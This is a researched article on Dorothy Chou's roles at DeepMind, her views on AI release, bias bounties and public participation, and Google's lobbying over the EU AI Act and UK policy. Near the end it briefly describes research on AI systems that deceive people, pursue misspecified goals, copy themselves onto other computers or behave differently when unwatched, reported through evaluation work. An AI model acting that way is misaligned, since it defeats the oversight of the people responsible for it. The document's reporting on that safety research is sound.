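# Dorothy Chou and DeepMind's public policy positions, 2020 to 2023

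## Chou's posts at DeepMind and who else spoke for the laboratory

Dorothy Chou, a technology policy and communications executive, was one of a small group of people who publicly explained the thinking of DeepMind, Google's London artificial intelligence laboratory. She worked there during the first serious attempts to write rules for AI, in which DeepMind had a great deal at stake. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021. The UK government set out a lighter approach in March 2023 and hosted an international summit on AI safety that November. How far Chou's statements count as company policy depends on which job she held when she made them, and accounts of her career disagree on that.

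Chou worked in public affairs, the part of a company that deals with governments, campaigners and the public and reports their concerns back to the company. In *AI Deep Dive*, an early 2023 interview on the podcast Tech'ed Up, she called it a "translational and relational job". She said that on a good day you explain the public interest to the company and help policymakers and the public make the technology work for them. Policymakers were choosing between horizontal regulation, which applies one set of rules to a technology in every industry that uses it, and sectoral regulation, in which each industry's regulator makes its own rules. Under the sectoral approach, a banking regulator would deal with AI in lending and a medicines regulator with AI in drug trials. By 2023 much of the debate had narrowed to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

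### DeepMind's place inside Google

Demis Hassabis, Mustafa Suleyman and Shane Legg founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most kinds of work at least as well as people. Google bought the company in 2014 but let it keep its name and London headquarters. When Chou spoke to Tech'ed Up, DeepMind had about 1,500 staff in the UK, France, Canada and the United States. She presented it primarily as a scientific institution, and her main example was AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins.

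That arrangement ended on 20 April 2023, when Google combined DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research group (Fortune, 2023). Google was then rushing to release generative AI products to compete with OpenAI's ChatGPT. Hassabis ran the merged laboratory, now called Google DeepMind, and its work moved closer to Google's products. Jennifer Beroshi, one of its policy leads, discussed this work in *Google DeepMind’s vision* (2024), a podcast by the telecoms and technology consultancy Analysys Mason. She listed AI research, scientific discovery and, increasingly, the models that power Google's applications, above all the Gemini family. A DeepMind official who talked about regulation in early 2023 therefore spoke for a research subsidiary, but a year later would have spoken for the group that built Google's main commercial models.

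The laboratory has since become even less separate from Google. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that on 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become the laboratory's chairman and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs Google DeepMind and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to the staff messages that Pichai and Hassabis made public in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. The Wall Street Journal reported in the same month that Google would also move some 90 people who assess the risks and social effects of AI out of the laboratory. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which relays the Journal's story, they would go to Google's global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy. Some of the team feared that the move would harm their work.

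### Chou's titles and their dates

Most of the evidence for Chou's posts comes from speaker biographies. Many of these are undated, but they can still be put in order.

- **Early 2023: Head of Public Affairs.** Tech'ed Up introduced her under this title. She mentions Ted Chiang's New Yorker essay on ChatGPT, which appeared in February 2023, and neither she nor the host refers to the April merger, so the recording probably falls between the two. An event biography from the same year, *Dorothy Chou*, has the same title.
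- **After April 2023: lead of "Policy & Public Engagement".** This wording appears in Slush's *Dorothy Chou*, a speaker page for the Helsinki start-up conference, and in The AI Summit London's *Dorothy Chou*. Both use the name Google DeepMind, which did not exist before the merger. Slush also ran the words "Head of Policy at DeepMind" across its page as a banner.
- **About 2025 to early 2026: Director of Public Engagement.** She has this title in SXSW London's *Dorothy Chou*, where she also leads something called the Public Engagement Lab. The festival held its first edition in June 2025. UCLPartners (2026), a health innovation partnership that works with the National Health Service, still called her "currently Director of Public Engagement" when it announced her as its chair on 11 February 2026.
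- **By mid-2026: Strategic Advisor.** UCLPartners' *Dorothy Chou*, a later staff page, puts the directorship in the past.

Nearly all her biographies give the number of companies that publish transparency reports, a practice she worked on at Google. The number is "more than 70" in biographies that place her in public affairs or policy and about 90 in those that place her at the head of the Public Engagement Lab, which supports the view that the lab post came later.

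Chou moved to an advisory role during the first half of 2026 or shortly after. Her biography at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a non-profit she joined as an adviser in April 2026, still describes her as leading the Lab. *How tech can earn public trust*, an Existential Hope podcast newsletter that advertises a contest closing on 31 July, says she "now advises DeepMind".

It is unclear when she joined. The only evidence is in the same newsletter, which says she ran the Public Engagement Lab for nine years. Counting back from mid-2026 gives a start in about 2017. Foresight Institute's *Dorothy Chou On How tech can earn public trust* repeats the nine-year figure, but it is a page for the same podcast episode, so it is not independent evidence. A start in about 2017 fits the rest of her career, since the policy change at Uber that her biographies link to her work there dates from January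 2016.

Taken literally, though, the nine years are hard to reconcile with her titles. In early 2023 she was Head of Public Affairs, and none of the biographies that use that title, or the later "Policy & Public Engagement" wording, mentions a Lab. Other people also did public engagement at DeepMind in the earlier years. Brittany Smith led "partnerships and public engagement on AI policy, human rights, and racial justice" at the laboratory, according to her profile at Data & Society, a research institute she was publishing with by November 2021. Chou may have run an engagement programme under another name alongside her main job, but nothing documents one. More probably, the nine years are her whole time at DeepMind, and whoever wrote the introduction applied her last title to all of them.

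### The people who ran policy

Several others at DeepMind held posts with "policy" in the title during the same period, and at least two of them could more accurately be called head of policy than Chou could.

Verity Harding became DeepMind's first global head of policy in 2016, after advising the British deputy prime minister Nick Clegg and then serving as Google's head of security policy in Europe. She also founded DeepMind's Policy and Partnerships team. In October 2017 she and a colleague announced a research unit on the social effects of AI in *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society* (Legassick and Harding, 2017). *Verity Harding*, published by Jesus College, Cambridge, describes her as on secondment from DeepMind to work on the history of technology governance. In 2022 she set up her own consultancy.

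The OECD's *Jennifer Bernal* lists Bernal as Acting Head of Policy and Partnerships. The page is undated, but the team would most likely have needed an acting head during Harding's secondment. Bernal is very probably the same person as Jennifer Beroshi, although no source says so outright. Beroshi was Head of Policy Strategy and Development when she spoke to Analysys Mason in June 2024. She said then that she had been at DeepMind for five years, after policy jobs for Google in California, in Washington and covering Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Bernal's biography lists the same three postings.

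The strongest evidence against calling Chou head of policy is the job titles of Nicklas Lundblad, a Swedish policy specialist who had spent 13 years at Google. OECD's *Nicklas Lundblad*, an entry in the speaker list for a 2023 OECD event, lists him as DeepMind's "Head of Global Policy and Public Affairs". That title included public affairs in the same year that Chou was Head of Public Affairs. Impact CEE's *Nicklas Lundblad*, a conference page from later in 2023, lists him as Director of Public Policy, responsible for the laboratory's "public policy strategy and engagement". Chou probably worked under or alongside him, though no organisation chart is public.

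DeepMind's lawyers also had a part in policy. Tom Lue was General Counsel and Head of Governance, responsible for the laboratory's legal position and internal rules. Stanford University's *Tom Lue* now lists him as vice-president of Frontier AI Global Affairs, overseeing the legal, public policy and safety governance teams. Communications was a separate job. Dex Hunter-Torricke was head of global communications and marketing by October 2023, when the Cambridge programme ThinkLab made him a visiting fellow (ThinkLab, 2023). Owen Larter is the current head of policy and public affairs, and Ditchley's *Owen Larter* credits him with the laboratory's work on regulation in the US, the UK, the EU and elsewhere.

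"Head of policy, 2020 to 2023" is therefore a poor label for Chou. The title "Head of Policy" comes from one conference banner, which Slush put up after April 2023. The biography beneath it says she "leads Policy & Public Engagement", which suggests that she had some responsibility for policy after the merger. But Harding held the global policy post at the start of the period, and Lundblad held it in 2023. No dated record gives Chou's title for 2020, 2021 or 2022. The evidence indicates that she was Head of Public Affairs in early 2023 and had probably been at DeepMind since about 2017. Her statements from these years are the views of a senior official whose job was to talk to the outside world, and they commit the company less than statements from Hassabis, Lundblad or Lue would.

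### Her earlier work at Google and Uber

Before joining DeepMind, Chou spent seven years at Google in communications and public policy, led corporate communications at Dropbox, and developed policy at Uber on consumer protection, safety and self-driving cars. Her biographies give most prominence to Google's Transparency Report.

The report began in April 2010 as a web page called the Government Requests tool. Governments regularly asked Google to take down content or hand over user data, and outsiders had little idea how often. In a post signed by its chief legal officer, David Drummond, Google (2010) promised to publish the number of these requests from each country every six months. It would also publish how many removal requests it had refused, but it could not yet do the same for user data requests.

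The first figures covered July to December 2009 and appeared on a map of the world. Brazil made the most requests of both kinds, with 291 to remove content and 3,663 for user data, TechNewsWorld reported. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, welcomed the tool but listed its gaps in a post. China was missing because its government treats such requests as state secrets, and American law restricted what Google could disclose about national security letters, which are secret demands for user information. The most secretive governments could therefore appear to make fewer requests than they did.

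Chou's own part is clearest two years later, in *More transparency into government requests* (Chou, 2012), which she wrote as a senior policy analyst to present the fifth set of data, for the second half of 2011. By then Google had added live charts of disruptions to its services, a section on requests from copyright holders, and notes on individual cases, though it still compiled the government figures by hand. Chou used the notes to point out that every set of data had included demands to take down political speech, some of them from Western democracies. Spanish regulators had asked Google to remove 270 search results that linked to blogs and newspaper articles about people including mayors and public prosecutors. A Polish public institution had asked it to remove links to a site that criticised the institution. Google refused both requests. The release was also the first to separate court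 orders from less formal requests in a way that let readers compare countries. On average, Google had complied with 65 percent of the court orders and 47 percent of the other requests. Chou conceded that the numbers offered only "a small window into what's happening on the web at large".

It is uncertain how much of this Chou created. The biographies from around 2023 list the first Transparency Report among the accountability structures she spent her career building. By 2026, UCLPartners made the stronger claim that she "created the industry's first Transparency Report". Drummond's announcement names no one on the team. Chou's 2012 post shows that she spoke for the project and knew it well, but not that she created it alone.

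The figures for her work at Uber need similar care. The 2023 event biography says she started a campaign with civil rights activists to help people with minor criminal records find work, which brought in about 7,000 new drivers. The policy itself is well documented. In January 2016 Fortune (2016) reported that Uber would stop rejecting Californian applicants for certain non-violent offences, such as petty theft and check fraud. Uber would also refer applicants it rejected over felony convictions to Proposition 47, a state law that allows some of those convictions to be reduced. Uber's *Ingrid's story*, a company profile of one such driver, gives a lower total of more than 3,300. That total covers only the change in California, so the larger one may include later recruits or other states. Neither Fortune nor Uber mentions Chou.

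Chou brought up Uber herself in the Tech'ed Up interview. She said the company had been "incredibly disruptive" and wondered whether it could have managed its conversations in a way that was "much more partnered with the transportation sector". The host, Niki Christoff, a former Uber colleague, joked about throwing cease-and-desist letters in the trash, and Chou agreed. By then Chou was asking AI companies to talk, before releasing their products, to the industries they might upend.

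## Chou's case for guardrails and public participation, 2022 to 2023

Chou set out her views in two interviews, one before and one after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. The investment firm Bridges Fund Management posted the first, a video titled *Tapping the impact potential of Artificial Intelligence, with DeepMind’s Dorothy Chou*, on 9 November 2022. In the text version, *Can AI help save the world?*, Chou talks mainly about who benefits from AI. The second, with Tech'ed Up in Washington in early 2023, was mainly about release and regulation. Chou called for a wider public say in AI before ChatGPT launched, so this cannot have been a response to it. Her criticism of early release is on record only after the launch, when OpenAI had a hugely popular chatbot and DeepMind had none on the market.

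### Early release and the launch of Bard

Chou told Tech'ed Up that companies should not beta-test transformative AI on the public. She acknowledged that developers have to let people use a system to learn whether it works and then adjust it, but said there was a range of options between "fully open" and "fully closed". For example, a company could test a system rigorously with many different people before opening it to everyone. She said DeepMind was already holding round tables with various industries on how they would use AI, because a technology needs a "public mandate".

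Chou thought that tools like ChatGPT could make a great difference to children with dyslexia, but she doubted that everyone should have them straight away. Her mother, a scientist, had tried ChatGPT and complained that it gave no citations and answered differently in Chinese. Chou worried that people were taking its output as fact and that nobody had told them to check it.

Chou gave no test for when a system is ready, and did not say who should decide or what result would make a company hold a product back. Hassabis took a similar position that spring. According to Axios' *AI leader says field's new territory is promising but risky* (2023), he wanted developers to use the scientific method to understand systems before releasing them, and DeepMind had an internal ethics review board. He also planned to release DeepMind's chatbot, Sparrow, more widely that year.

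Google released Bard first. It had announced the chatbot in February, and on 21 March 2023 it opened it to people in the United States and Britain who joined a waiting list. Google called Bard an experiment and asked users for feedback. Seven weeks later it dropped the waiting list and opened Bard in about 180 countries and territories. The March launch was somewhere in the middle of Chou's scale because Google limited access, but it was also a beta test on the public in the ordinary sense of the words.

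Chou does not mention Bard in the interview, which she may have given before or after the March launch. The launch shows that DeepMind's rule did little to constrain its parent company, but it does not show that DeepMind broke the rule, because DeepMind had not built Bard.

In 2024 Chou based her case for caution on Google's position, whereas in 2023 she had based it on what the public was owed. She was speaking on a panel in Stockholm, recorded by the investing podcast Billion Dollar Moves. She mentioned there that she had been at the laboratory for seven years, which supports a start in about 2017. When the moderator reminded her that she had recently suggested OpenAI released its technology too soon, Chou answered that OpenAI "can take risks that we can't take", because a big technology company owned DeepMind and companies at different stages make different trade-offs. As an example of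 restraint, she said DeepMind had held back its first language model paper until it could publish it alongside a catalogue of the harms such models might cause.

Sandro Gianella, who ran OpenAI's policy work in Europe and the Middle East, was on the same panel and made a fuller case for early release than the one Chou had conceded. He said developers already had access to the model behind ChatGPT but few had built anything on it, whereas putting it in a chat window let ordinary people find its biases and errors and made politicians pay attention. Chou's story supports him up to a point, since her mother found two real weaknesses in one evening. But most users are not scientists, and they suffer the consequences of errors they fail to notice. OpenAI was not wholly committed to early release, though. Gianella said it had publicly shown its video generator, Sora, but was talking to film-makers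 before making it a product, which is close to what Chou had recommended.

### Three levers for changing company behaviour

Chou told Tech'ed Up that she first looked for goals she shared with policymakers. She assumed that they too wanted generative AI to be grounded (able to back up its statements with real sources), accurate, fair and, if possible, harmless. The next question was how to give companies a reason to meet those goals.

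Chou does not discuss catastrophic risk, such as people losing control of an AI system or using one to build a weapon, in either interview. When the Tech'ed Up host joked about humans ending up as the pets of robots, Chou laughed and the conversation moved on. On the Stockholm panel, the moderator asked about the 2023 warning that AI could cause human extinction. Gianella answered, and Chou did not address it when her turn came. These exchanges are not enough to tell what she thought of the danger. The harms she talked about were misinformation, bias, and benefits that go to people already well served.

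For the means, she borrowed from Lawrence Lessig, an American legal scholar. In *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), Lessig argued that four things constrain what people do: law, social norms, markets and architecture. Architecture is the way the world around us is built. A speed bump slows drivers with no police officer present, and on the internet software does the same kind of work. Chou named three of the four as the main ones:

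- **Markets.** Investors can demand that AI companies meet standards of accuracy and fairness before they get any money. Her example was Atomico, a European venture capital firm with which she invested, which wrote environmental, social and diversity requirements into its terms when it led a deal.
- **Company norms.** Companies can apply the same principles when they decide what to release. The wider field can set conditions for papers submitted to conferences, and stop using data sets that it knows to be badly biased.
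- **Law.** Governments can then spread the behaviour they want to see to everyone.

Chou left out architecture, which for an AI company would mean what data a model learns from, what it refuses to do and who can access it. She said plenty about training data elsewhere in the interview, so she evidently thought it mattered. But architecture is what a laboratory controls most directly, and leaving it off the list avoids the question of how far the law should regulate a model's design.

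Chou thought that investors, executives and boards were affecting how AI entered society much faster than governments were. That may well have been true in 2023, but a story she told suggests that markets are an unreliable way to get the results she wanted. On Billion Dollar Moves, recorded in Stockholm, she described a friend, one of the most technically able women at DeepMind, who had left to start a mental health company. The friend had a working product and paying customers, but none of the hundreds of venture capital firms she approached over a year invested.

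### What she wanted from the law

Chou also wanted legislation. She told Tech'ed Up that the internet had never had horizontal regulation, and that the United States in particular had regulated it sector by sector. She thought AI still needed sectoral rules, but that they were not enough, because AI spreads very fast, needs no new infrastructure, and can either entrench or disrupt existing power. She therefore also called for guardrails, meaning limits on where people may apply AI, how they build it, who gets access and who is responsible. This puts her closer to the horizontal side of the argument, though she never says that one statute should cover everything. She endorses no particular bill in either interview and does not mention the EU's AI Act, even though the host notes that she was working with European regulators at the time.

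One of her biggest fears was that legislators would write rules around the systems of the day that would be obsolete by the time they took effect. Her example to the Stockholm audience in 2024 was the American executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report to the government if they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. She said the number was not very meaningful when everything was becoming more efficient. She was right that it is a crude measure, since a better training method can produce an equally capable model with less computing. But the order also told the Commerce Department to keep the threshold up to date, which is one way to stop a precise rule from becoming obsolete. A law that only requires AI to be fair or accurate will last longer, but somebody still has to decide what those words mean for a given system, and companies will do so if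 regulators cannot.

Chou argued more broadly that the old division of responsibility had broken down. Under that division, as she summarized it, scientists should keep innovating, companies should support them, and the government should regulate. She attributed the division to John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), on which she said most American systems are based.

Rawls did not say that. His book sets out principles for a society's main institutions, such as its constitution and economic system, and gives no such roles to scientists or companies. American institutions are also much older than the book. Chou was probably thinking of an idea from his later essay "The Basic Structure as Subject", which philosophers call the division of moral labour. If the main institutions keep background conditions fair, people and associations can pursue their own aims within the rules without correcting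 every injustice themselves. Rawls still thought that everyone has a duty not to harm others and to support just institutions.

Her conclusion does not depend on Rawls, however. Regulators can only do their part if they understand what they are regulating, and Chou said that the scientists who build cutting-edge technology are best able to forecast its effects. Scientists therefore have to take on some of the responsibility, at the very least by telling governments what they know. This does not require abandoning the old division of responsibility, since a government could hire its own experts and test the systems itself.

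### Paying people to find bias

Chou's most concrete proposal came from computer security, where companies run "bug bounty" programmes that pay outside hackers for reporting weaknesses in their software, which the companies then repair. Chou told Tech'ed Up that AI needed the same thing for bias and "a number of things" besides, with people dedicated to breaking the systems who would also work with the companies to improve them.

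She gave a little more detail in Stockholm, where she described a norm called responsible disclosure. In her account, companies pay hackers according to the quality of what they find, and hackers report a fault within 90 days so that the company can patch it before the public learns of it. This combines responsible disclosure with the separate practice of paying for reports. Responsible disclosure means telling the company privately before telling the public, with or without a reward, and the 90 days are usually the time the company has to fix the fault. The deadline is the difficult part for AI. Chou conceded that some faults in AI systems might need three more years of research to fix, and she asked, without offering an answer, what it would be responsible to release in that case.

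Twitter had already tried something much like her proposal. In September 2020 Colin Madland, a white doctoral student, noticed that the site's automatic photo cropping favoured his face over a Black colleague's. Thousands of users then ran their own tests. According to Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021), the company's machine learning ethics team investigated for four months and found that the algorithm did tend to favour white people over Black people and women over men. The team's director, Rumman Chowdhury, thought that users who found such problems were giving companies free labour. So Twitter (2021) published the code and invited anyone to look for further harms between 30 July and 6 August 2021.

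Deciding what counted as a finding was harder than in security. A hacker either gets into a system or does not, as one of Twitter's researchers told Tech Brew, but people disagree about what is harmful and what is fair. The team wrote a scoring guide and had four outside and in-house experts judge the entries. Entrants got more points for explaining why a bias would harm a community, and for biases that affected more than one marginalised group or a larger number of people. Sasha Costanza-Chock of the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, praised much of the guide but objected to giving more points for biases that affected more people. Costanza-Chock said that small groups often suffer the worst harms, and that the rule discouraged people from looking for bias against trans people, for example. Chou had made much the same complaint about technology that works for the majority and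 is merely "good enough" for everyone else.

The contest drew some 30 entries, most of them in the last few hours, and the team had less than two days to grade them. Bogdan Kulynych, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, won by showing that the algorithm preferred faces that were young, slim and light-skinned. The next two entries found a bias against people with white or grey hair and a preference for English over Arabic script, according to Platformer's *How Twitter got research right*. Others found that the algorithm rarely picked out people in wheelchairs. Twitter had not reported any of these biases from its own investigation. It paid only $7,000 for the findings, in five prizes of between $500 and $3,500, as Tech Brew (2021) reported.

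The trial provides much less evidence about repair. Twitter had begun to retire the algorithm in May, after using it for more than three years on some 200 million people a day, so the winners mostly found faults in something the company was already giving up. A bounty on a live product would have been a harder test. Tech Monitor reported advice that companies running such contests should say beforehand what they can change and how long it will take, because participants who have found a bias may be angry about it.

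Twitter described the contest as a one-off and warned that it would close any report of bias sent to its permanent security programme as "Not Applicable". Chowdhury hoped to make the contest permanent, but Twitter broke up her team in November 2022, after Elon Musk bought the company. A volunteer successor, Bias Buccaneers, involved Microsoft, Twitter and others in its first contest. It told the OECD's public-sector innovation observatory that it hoped to hold at least two more in 2023.

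When Chou made her proposal, there was good evidence that outsiders find biases that a company's own staff miss, but little evidence that companies would keep paying them or fix what they found. Costanza-Chock thought bounties help only alongside internal review, independent auditors and substantial regulation. Chou also spoke of working with policymakers to build the scheme, but did not say whether the law should require companies to take part.

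### The knowledge gap and the participation gap

Chou told Bridges that DeepMind's policy work had two priorities. One was to close the "knowledge gap" by helping people understand what AI could do "in its best form" and imagine the future together. The other was to close the "participation gap" by bringing in people who had traditionally been excluded to discuss how AI affects their communities. Both were part of a "renegotiation of the social contract", in which society would work out what it wants the technology to do, which decisions computers may take under human oversight, and what people can do when something goes wrong.

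Her example for the first was a project with Central Saint Martins, the London design school, on what a future robot should look like. Eight of the ten designs dealt with the environment and sustainability. Such a project can help a company learn what young designers care about, but it teaches little about AI. A programme that explains the technology "in its best form" could also easily become promotion.

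Chou had a stronger case for public participation than for guardrails. She had been trying out a collection of AI-generated images. A search for Scarlett Johansson gave a fairly accurate likeness, but Serena Williams came out as a brutal caricature of a Black woman, and Gemma Chan's name brought up only "Asian fetish images". Chou blamed this on who builds the systems and who labels the data. She told Tech'ed Up about one remedy, the Obsidian Collection in Chicago. Its founder, a retired woman from a mainly Black community, had asked her son to look up an event from her childhood on Google, and he found nothing. When such events did appear, outsiders had usually told the story. The founder set out to digitise Black archives around the world and let Black communities label their own data.

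Chou thought that nobody could assemble a perfect data set, but that it was enough to expose a model to contrasting ones, much as people revise their childhood views when they meet others who grew up differently. She also asked whether an intelligence that fails people at the margins can be called general. She admitted that such archives are slow to build and nobody had settled who should get paid.

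All of this could improve AI systems without giving the people involved any say in what companies do with those systems. That is the main criticism of company-run participation, and some of DeepMind's own researchers made it a month before the Bridges video appeared. In *Power to the People?*, Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) reviewed the history of such efforts. Three of the seven authors worked at DeepMind and three at Google, and the lead author, Abeba Birhane, did the work as a DeepMind intern. They quote the planning scholar Sherry Arnstein, who wrote in 1969 that participation without a redistribution of power lets those in charge claim they considered every side while only some sides benefit. They also note that American companies took up participatory design in the 1970s and 1980s mainly to make better office products at lower cost.

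Chou had suggested to Bridges that language models could catalogue and preserve dying languages. Birhane and colleagues describe a related case. In 2018, Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in ten days, enough to build tools such as speech recognition. They then refused to share the recordings with companies, arguing that outsiders' tools would shape the future of the language. Birhane and colleagues consider that power to refuse part of what made the project worthwhile. The Obsidian Collection might meet the same standard if the communities that label the data also control who uses it, but Chou does not discuss whether they do.

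The paper concludes most firmly that participation organised by private companies cannot replace democratic politics, because invited participants lack citizens' right to hold decision-makers to account. Distrust is also a practical problem. Partnership on AI's *Guiding Principles for Ethical Participatory Engagement* warns that many people, especially in marginalised communities, are wary of contributing to company-led projects.

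No direct reply from Chou to the paper has been found, but she would probably have accepted part of it. She called participation "a huge, huge problem in tech that we haven't figured out", regretted the decline of trade unions, where people used to work these questions out, and described elected governments as a company's "biggest user signal". She came closest to a defence in Stockholm, where she cited DeepMind's research on "decolonial AI", on fairness and on the viewpoints missing from companies based in the global North. Shakir Mohamed and William Isaac, who helped write *Power to the People?*, had also worked on the decolonial research. That research shows that DeepMind let its staff publish serious criticism of the industry. But neither Chou nor the paper names a case in which outsiders could have stopped DeepMind from building or releasing something.

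## DeepMind's dealings with UK and EU policymakers up to the 2023 summit

Chou called for guardrails without saying which companies should bear the legal duties. European governments had to settle that question, and in Brussels they debated it mainly with Google. DeepMind made at least two submissions under its own name in 2021 and became much more visible in 2023, when the British government began to focus on the dangers of future models.

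### First answers to Brussels, 2020 and 2021

The European Commission published a white paper on regulating AI in February 2020. According to Business Insider India's *Google responds to European Commission's call for responsible AI* (2020), Google replied on 29 May. In *Responding to the European Commission’s AI white paper*, Google accepted tighter rules for riskier uses but wanted a more careful definition of "high-risk". It favoured a largely sectoral system, in which existing regulators would assess AI within the reviews they already ran, for example of medical devices. Where no regulator covered a risky use, companies would assess themselves against official guidance.

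The European Commission took comments on its draft AI Act until 6 August 2021 and received 304, according to the legal news site JD Supra. DeepMind sent its own response. A month later, it described one part of that response in a letter to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was preparing voluntary guidance on AI risk. In the letter, *Request for Information* (2021), DeepMind said it had told the EU that AI needed "harmonised global governance". It added in a footnote that the comments were its own and not Google's.

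The letter to NIST gives more detail about what DeepMind wanted. DeepMind asked for developers to consider risks while still designing their research, because bias can come from how they frame a problem or label data. It said somebody had to set thresholds for when a system is "trustworthy enough" to use, and that this meant engaging the groups most at risk. It also raised longer-term dangers, such as language systems that deceive people or satisfy a badly specified goal without doing what their designers meant. However, DeepMind did not propose any thresholds itself, and early risk assessment was easy to support because the guidance was voluntary.

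### The dispute over general-purpose models

The draft AI Act sorted AI systems by their use. It would ban a few uses, such as social scoring, and require high-risk systems, for example in education or policing, to pass a conformity assessment before going on sale. Most other systems would face light duties or none. A large language model is hard to classify this way because it has no particular use until somebody gives it one. Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, made this point to TIME and added that even the people who build such models do not know everything they can do (Perrigo, 2023, *Big Tech Is Already Lobbying to Water Down Europe's AI Rules*).

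The Commission at first saw no need to define general-purpose AI, since the Act regulated only high-risk uses. But in 2022 France was chairing the Council of the EU, where member governments negotiate laws, and it proposed that companies making general-purpose systems should assess them too, under lighter rules than those for high-risk systems. *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (Schyns, 2023) describes the reaction. It is a report for the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, which obtained official documents through freedom of information requests.

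Google told the Commission that the French plan "completely shifts the burden" to model makers. Marian Croak, Google's vice-president for responsible AI, had already argued for a clearer division of responsibility between those who provide AI and those who deploy it, at a Politico event that Google sponsored that April. Brando Benifei, one of the two members leading the European Parliament's work on the Act, also took part. In a paper sent to the Commission in July, Google argued that general-purpose systems are "not themselves high-risk" because nobody designs them for a specific purpose, and that their makers would find some of the Act's requirements, including those on data governance and transparency, difficult or impossible to meet in practice.

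Google was right that the maker of a language model cannot know whether a customer will use it to write advertisements or to screen job applicants, and the second use needs far more care. But the customer usually cannot see what data the model learned from, and cannot retrain it. More than 50 institutions and experts argued in an open letter in April 2023 that an exemption would excuse the companies that make the most important choices. Since the maker and the customer each know things the other does not, the sensible answer is to give both duties. The Parliament's parties disagreed about how to do that. The Greens and the Left wanted to treat any system with indeterminate uses as high-risk, while the liberal Renew group wanted to hold the original makers only to rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

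The outcome mattered to DeepMind, since one of Schyns's examples of general-purpose AI is a DeepMind system that could perform over 600 tasks. But the arguments and lobbying meetings she documents were Google's. By mid-January 2023, members of the Parliament had recorded 1,012 meetings with lobbyists about AI. Google had 28 of them, more than any other organisation, and the European Consumer Organisation came second with 18. The true totals were probably higher, because most members did not have to report their meetings, and neither did any of their assistants, who do much of the drafting.

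In late 2022 the Council agreed to apply some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems, but left the Commission to work out the difficult parts later. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) attributes this to an intense push by the big technology companies. The companies may well have influenced the result, but the evidence does not prove that they caused it. The Council negotiates in private, and its minutes show that some member states wanted to leave general-purpose AI out altogether. The US government had also sent the Council's Czech presidency a paper with much the same objections as Google's.

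Google did not respond to Perrigo's request for comment in time for his article, so its position here comes from the 2022 paper, where it also said that the high-risk label could harm consumers and hamper innovation in Europe. Members of the Parliament soon resumed the argument because of ChatGPT, and the lobbying grew. Corporate interests accounted for 66 percent of members' meetings on AI in 2023, up from 56 percent over 2019–2022, according to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*.

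### Britain's lighter plan

The British government announced in July 2022 that it would leave AI to existing regulators, which suited Google much better. When the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee examined the plan on 22 February 2023, Google sent Jen Gennai, who led its responsible innovation team. DeepMind had no witness, though it was the country's best-known AI laboratory. The committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) shows that Gennai supported broad principles that each sector's regulator would apply. She said privacy and discrimination law already covered much of what Google does with AI, and advised Britain to build on the work of international standards bodies. Hugh Milward of Microsoft more bluntly called the EU a model of "how not to do it".

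Katherine Fletcher, a Conservative MP, asked about a case in which people tell a very capable system to solve climate change and it decides to get rid of all the cows, or all the people. Gennai replied that she did not share the worry that AI might get out of control, because humans set a system's objective, choose its data and monitor it. This does not answer Fletcher's question, because in her example people do set the objective, and the harm comes from how the system pursues it. DeepMind had described that kind of failure to NIST 17 months earlier.

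The government's white paper, published in March, gave regulators five principles, including safety, fairness and accountability, to apply in their own fields. It proposed no new AI regulator. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer and a member of the AI Council, which advised the government, welcomed the paper in the government's press release. She said a context-based approach would help regulation keep pace with AI. Her endorsement put DeepMind somewhat closer to supporting sector-by-sector regulation than Chou was, but the five principles also applied to every sector, as guidance rather than law.

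### Hassabis and the promises of summer 2023

Two months later the government was discussing much larger dangers. On 24 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Hassabis and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic in Downing Street. On 30 May all three executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, which said that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gave no probability of extinction and proposed no policy, but by signing it Hassabis publicly endorsed a concern that Google's witness had played down in Parliament three months earlier.

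Sunak announced on 12 June that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models for safety research. The wording left unclear whether researchers would get access before release, when they might find a dangerous fault in time, or only afterwards, ahead of other outsiders.

On 21 July, Google joined six other companies in making voluntary commitments to the White House, and it did so for the whole company. The signatories agreed to let outsiders test new models before release, to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run it), and to develop ways of marking AI-generated material. They also agreed to offer bounties, contests or prizes to people who report weaknesses, much as Chou had suggested for bias. The testing and bounty promises covered only models more powerful than the best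 then available, so Google did not have to apply them retroactively to Bard.

Five days later, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic set up the Frontier Model Forum to support safety research and share good practice. It was an industry body with no power to compel its members.

### Testing models for extreme risks

DeepMind's researchers had meanwhile been working out what safety testing should involve. Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind was the lead author of *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, published in May 2023 with co-authors from universities, OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere. The paper defined extreme risks as risks of harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or comparable disruption to society.

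Shevlane and his co-authors proposed two kinds of test. Dangerous capability evaluations examine what a model could do if someone misused it or it pursued harmful goals of its own. For example, testers would check whether it can carry out cyberattacks, help someone acquire weapons, manipulate people or copy itself onto other computers. Alignment evaluations check whether the model is inclined to use such abilities harmfully, including in unusual situations and when it might not expect anyone to be watching.

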